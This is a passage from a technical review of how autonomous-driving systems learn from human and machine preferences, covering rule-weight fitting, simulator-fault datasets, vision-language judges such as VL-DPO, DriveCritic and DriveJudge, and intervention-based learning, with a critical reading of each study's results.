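| Drive | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score with weights 0.3 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 0.3 |
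|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.15 |

A, which stays further back, scores higher with the first pair of weights, and B, which goes more slowly, scores higher with the second. A smaller weight makes a condition matter more here, because the smallest number decides the score. C breaks the speed limit, so no positive weights can raise its score above zero. To fit a person's answers, the program draws 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the set that orders the most pairs as the person did.

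Eight people took part in the study. For each of two scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, the researchers simulated 100 drives that all obeyed the rules and formed 50 pairs with differences large enough to see. They trained on 35 of each person's answers and tested on the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits. They compared their method with a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier.

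In a separate safety test, they paired drives that obeyed the stop sign with drives that broke the rule, and checked how often each method preferred the lawful one:

| Method | Accuracy, stop sign | Accuracy, crossing | Prefers lawful drive | Prefers lawful drive, after training on 50 such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rules | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
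| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

The methods predicted people's preferences about equally well, but the two baselines ranked the unlawful drive higher more than half the time. Their first training set contained only lawful drives, so people's answers provided no evidence about breaking the rule. From someone who likes stopping close to the line, the baselines might even learn that a smaller margin is better, and they could then extend this to a negative margin. Adding simulated violations largely or completely fixed the problem, at least for violations of the same kind.

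The safety figures come from one participant and one scenario, but the 100% figure follows from the mathematics, so it doesn't depend on the sample. However, it covers only what the formula includes. If the formula leaves out cyclists, a car can endanger one and still get a positive score.

*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) replaces the random search with a solver that can find the best weights, given enough time. The paper tests the method on recordings of Formula 1 races at Monza, using the finishing order to rank the drivers' performances. After learning from three earlier races, the method correctly ordered 85.3% of pairs from the 2025 race, compared with an average of 78.8% for random search. When cars that didn't finish were excluded, it did no better than random search. Because the finishing order is an objective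 result, the test shows that the method can handle long recordings of human driving, but not that it can learn a driver's or passenger's preferences from them.

### Learning from a traffic simulator's mistakes

Programs trained to imitate recorded traffic make mistakes, which can serve as the examples of bad behaviour that logs lack. Some of these mistakes arise because the recording car can't see everything. If a driver brakes for an obstacle that a lorry hides from the recording car, the log contains the braking but not the obstacle, so a simulator may learn that cars sometimes stop for no reason.

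*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* introduces CRAFT15K, a June 2026 dataset of such mistakes. The researchers took 15,000 one-second scenes from Waymo's logs and had a simulator continue each one 32 times with different random seeds, for 480,000 runs in total. A program checked every vehicle at every step for six faults: colliding, stopping without reason, disobeying traffic lights, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and jittering. It marked about 13% of steps as faulty. In the training data, collisions made up 38% of the faults and unexplained stops 27%.

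These labels train an evaluator that scores each vehicle's behaviour from 0 to 1. The evaluator learns from the individual labels and from two kinds of comparison. Within a run, normal driving should score higher than the faulty driving that follows it. Between runs, the evaluator compares the same vehicle's behaviour at the same moment and uses the Bradley–Terry model to favour the better version.

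The researchers left the simulator unchanged. At each step, they multiplied the probability of each possible move by $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the evaluator's score, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. If the simulator gives braking a probability of 0.7 and continuing 0.3, and the evaluator scores them 0.1 and 0.9, the probability of braking falls to 0.32.

The table shows the percentage of scenes in which at least one moving vehicle committed each fault:

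| | Collision | Leaving the road | Traffic-light fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human logs | 5.2% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulator alone | 15.7% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| With an evaluator trained on human logs | 19.9% | 23.6% | 38.7% |
| With an evaluator trained on simulated runs, individual labels only | 15.0% | 17.3% | 36.1% |
| With an evaluator trained on simulated runs, labels and comparisons | 10.8% | 16.6% | 26.6% |

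An evaluator trained on human logs made the simulator worse, while one trained on the simulator's own mistakes improved it. This is unusually direct evidence for learning from synthetic trajectories. Most of the reduction in collisions and traffic-light violations came from adding comparisons.

But the tests for success closely resemble the checks that produced the labels, and those checks don't always match human judgement. The checks found traffic-light faults in a fifth of the replayed human scenes, partly because they count waiting at a green light as a fault, even though a person might be waiting for a pedestrian.

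The evaluator also lowered the simulation's score on Waymo's standard realism measure from 0.765 to 0.719. The researchers argue that this measure rewards copying the logs, including stops whose cause the recording car couldn't detect. In their example, a simulated car that stopped in the middle of an empty road scored higher than one that kept moving.

That can't be the whole explanation. With the evaluator, the average distance between simulated and recorded positions fell from 3.9 metres to 3.5, but the distance for the closest of the 32 runs rose from 2.0 metres to 3.3. The closest run was then almost as far off as the average, which suggests that the runs had become much more alike. That would be a serious drawback in a simulator meant to supply varied trajectories for comparison.

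### A vision-language model chooses the best trajectory

Six automatic checks can catch definite faults but can't determine whether a lawful manoeuvre is sensible. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) gave that task to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google. First, a driving model trained by imitation proposed 12 trajectories for the next five seconds of each scene. Gemini received recent camera images, the car's speed and route, and an overhead drawing of each trajectory. It had to describe the scene, identify important objects and risks, and then choose one trajectory. Each choice produced 11 preference pairs, with the chosen trajectory preferred to each of the others, but didn't rank the 11 rejected trajectories against each other.

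The driving model then trained on the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward function:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^w}{\pi^w_{\text{ref}}} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^l}{\pi^l_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Here $\pi^w$ and $\pi^l$ are the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected trajectories, and "ref" marks the probabilities before this training. As before, $\sigma(z)$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At first, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying the chosen trajectory's probability by 1.5 and halving the rejected trajectory's probability reduces the loss to −log 0.75, or 0.29.

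To test the result, Xu and colleagues used Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, in which human raters gave three trajectories in each scene a score from 0 to 10. If a model's trajectory comes close enough to one of the three, it receives that trajectory's score. The researchers trained on 2,037 scenes and tested on 479. "Distance" is the average distance from the trajectory that raters liked best:

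| Training | Rater score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.20 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Copying the top-rated human trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Copying, then pairs from human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Copying, then Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Copying good human trajectories improved the driving model's rater score much more than training on Gemini's preference pairs alone. Once the model had learned to copy those trajectories, training on Gemini's pairs added 0.32 points and training on the human pairs added 0.17. Gemini supplied 11 pairs per scene and the human ratings only three, so the larger gain doesn't show that Gemini was the better judge. Gemini's pairs also compared trajectories that the driving model had proposed, which may have made them more useful for correcting its mistakes. The human pairs still brought the model closer to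 the trajectory that people liked best.

Gemini's choices were only slightly better than the original model's top choices, with rater scores of 7.30 and 7.23 respectively. Training on them still improved the policy substantially, as T-REX's policy did with crowd labels that were only modestly accurate.

### When rule-based scores contradict people

Human ratings are expensive, and Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, complain that no public guide explains what separates a 7 from an 8. A rule-based score is cheap and every deduction has a stated reason. A widely used one, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), has the form

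$$\text{score} = (\text{product of penalties}) \times (\text{weighted average of quality scores})$$

The penalties are for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and disobeying traffic lights. Any one of them can reduce the score to zero. The quality scores measure qualities such as progress, comfort and lane keeping.

Trained drivers averaged 0.90 on this score in one standard test set. They should get nearly full marks if the score matched human judgement, but they lost points, mainly for lane keeping and progress. The lane score falls to zero if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, even if it is passing a stopped lorry. The progress score compares the car with a planner that ignores much of the context, so a driver who slows down out of caution loses points.

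Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs from scenes in which these two scores might be misleading. Each pair contains the human driver's real trajectory and an alternative from a fixed library. In some pairs, one trajectory keeps to the lane and the other makes more progress. In the rest, only progress differs. The lead researcher labelled the 1,166 test pairs. EPDMS matched only 41.4% of these labels, and GPT-5 matched 55.2%. DriveCritic, a smaller vision-language model that Song and colleagues trained for this task, matched 76.0%.

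The researchers looked for scenes where EPDMS was likely to fail, so the 41.4% doesn't describe ordinary driving. In the 503 test pairs that differ only in progress, the human trajectory is always the slower one, so EPDMS always scores the alternative higher. The annotator chose the alternative in 199 of these pairs.

DriveCritic's result has a different weakness, which is that the model may simply favour trajectories that look human. The annotator preferred the human driver's trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 pairs (78.2%), so a program that could recognise human driving and always chose it would beat DriveCritic without understanding the scene. The training labels encourage this shortcut, because the researchers automatically marked the human trajectory as better in all 2,626 pairs that involved lane keeping. GPT-5 labelled the others. The researchers included both pairs in which the human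 kept to the lane and pairs in which the human left it, which prevents DriveCritic from simply favouring one of those, but not from favouring trajectories that look human. Testing it on pairs without a human trajectory would show whether it does.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, keep the rules but let a vision-language model decide which of them apply. Suppose one car moves around roadworks and another waits behind them, and three quality scores have equal weights:

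| | Progress | Comfort | Lane keeping | Average | Average without lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves around | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Waits | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

When all the rules apply, waiting at the roadworks scores higher than moving around them. This reverses if the model recognises the roadworks and switches off the lane rule. The rules calculate distances from exact data, so the model never has to estimate them from an image.

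To train DriveJudge, Sun and colleagues searched for human driving with low rule-based scores and asked annotators whether it was reasonable. This gave 33,577 two-second examples, 15.3% of them labeled unreasonable. When annotators considered a drive reasonable but a rule scored it low, the researchers took this as evidence that the rule didn't apply. They then trained the model further on DriveCritic's preference pairs.

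On 1,083 test examples, DriveJudge scored a randomly chosen reasonable drive higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS and 50% for guessing. On preference pairs, it agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic and 56.5% for EPDMS.

Sun and colleagues left 304 of DriveCritic's 1,166 test pairs out of the preference test as ambiguous. Their example shows two safe trajectories, one creeping forward and the other standing still, and forcing a choice between such options adds noise. But the published figures suggest that the annotator had preferred the human driver's trajectory in all 304 removed pairs. The annotator originally preferred the human trajectory in 912 pairs. One baseline chooses the trajectory closer to the human driver's, which in these pairs must be the human's own. It was right on 70.5% of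 the remaining 862 pairs, or 608, which is exactly 304 fewer than 912.

Unless some labels changed, the annotator had preferred the human drive in every removed pair. The number of removed pairs also exactly matches the number of progress-only pairs with that label. The filter therefore seems to have removed every case in which the annotator preferred a slower human drive to a faster alternative that was otherwise equal under the rules. Many of these cases may have been ambiguous, but they were also the ones that tested whether a score rewards justified caution. Their removal would explain nearly all of the rise in EPDMS's agreement from 41.4% to 56.5%.

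### From one intervention to several comparisons

A person can also judge dangerous behaviour before it happens. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a supervisor sees the car's predicted path and takes over if it leads to a crash or off the road. In earlier methods, the supervisor had to imagine this path, and each correction usually taught the car only about the state in which it occurred.

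Their method works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action $a_n$, such as driving straight on.
2. A program predicts the states that would follow if the car kept repeating that action.
3. If the person expects a failure, they take over with a different action $a_h$, such as steering left.
4. The program records that $a_h$ is better than $a_n$ in each of the next $L$ predicted states.
5. The policy trains to copy the person's actions in the states where they took over, and to make $a_h$ more probable than $a_n$ in the predicted states.

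With $L = 5$, one correction gives five comparisons in states the car never entered. Each comparison has one side from the person and one from the policy. The prediction provides dangerous situations that are missing from logs.

If $L$ is too small, the comparisons won't reach the most dangerous states, but if it is too large, the correction may no longer suit the predicted state. For example, steering gently to the left might avoid a parked van 20 metres ahead, but at 3 metres the driver would have to brake hard. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy can fall short of the person, and it includes a term for each problem. One term covers the mismatch between the states in the comparisons and those the policy visits, and another covers the error in the labels. A third covers imperfect training.

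A comparison between two actions can be correct even when the better action is a poor one to copy. At 3 metres from the van, for example, a gentle turn may still be better than driving straight on. Cai and colleagues tested their method in simulated driving and robot manipulation, with both automated and human supervisors, and found that it needed fewer demonstrations and less monitoring to reach nearly optimal policies. The person still has to supervise the training, and the predictions have to be accurate enough to reveal the danger.

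### Human effort and results

The studies use different measures of success, so their results don't form a ranking. They do show where each method needs people:

| Study | Human work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helou and colleagues | 40,560 judgements by 65 people | Models predicted 76% to 82% of pooled preferences |
| Karagulle and colleagues | 50 pairs per person and scenario, plus experts to write the rules | 77% and 91% of held-out preferences predicted |
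| *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* | Human logs and six hand-written checks, but no preference labels | Scenes with collisions fell from 15.7% to 10.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Ratings of three trajectories in each of 2,037 training scenes | Rater score rose from 7.29 to 8.16 |
| Song and colleagues | One person labelled 1,166 test pairs; training labels were automatic | 76.0% agreement with that person |
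| Sun and colleagues | Annotations of 10,732 stretches of driving | 82.8% agreement on the filtered pairs |
| Cai and colleagues | A supervisor watches the training and intervenes | Fewer demonstrations needed than with earlier methods |

Automatic judges reduced the number of preference labels people had to provide, but people still had to write rules, rate good trajectories or check the results. VL-DPO is the only study here that measured human and automatic contributions separately on the same task. Copying the top-rated human trajectories added 0.55 points to the rater score, while Gemini's pairs alone added 0.15. Collecting a few good human trajectories first and then generating many comparisons gave the highest score.

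Personal preferences are harder to automate because neither a crowd's votes nor a general-purpose model can show how a particular passenger wants to be driven. Karagulle and colleagues found that comparing even 50 pairs could overwhelm a participant. Actively selecting the pairs could reduce the number of questions, and they name this as their next step.

Most of these tests also do not include actual driving. Helou et al., Karagulle et al. and Song et al. measured agreement on pairs, and Xu et al. scored planned trajectories without having a car follow them. In the traffic simulations and in Cai et al.'s experiments, each action changed what happened next, so small errors could build up as they do on a road.
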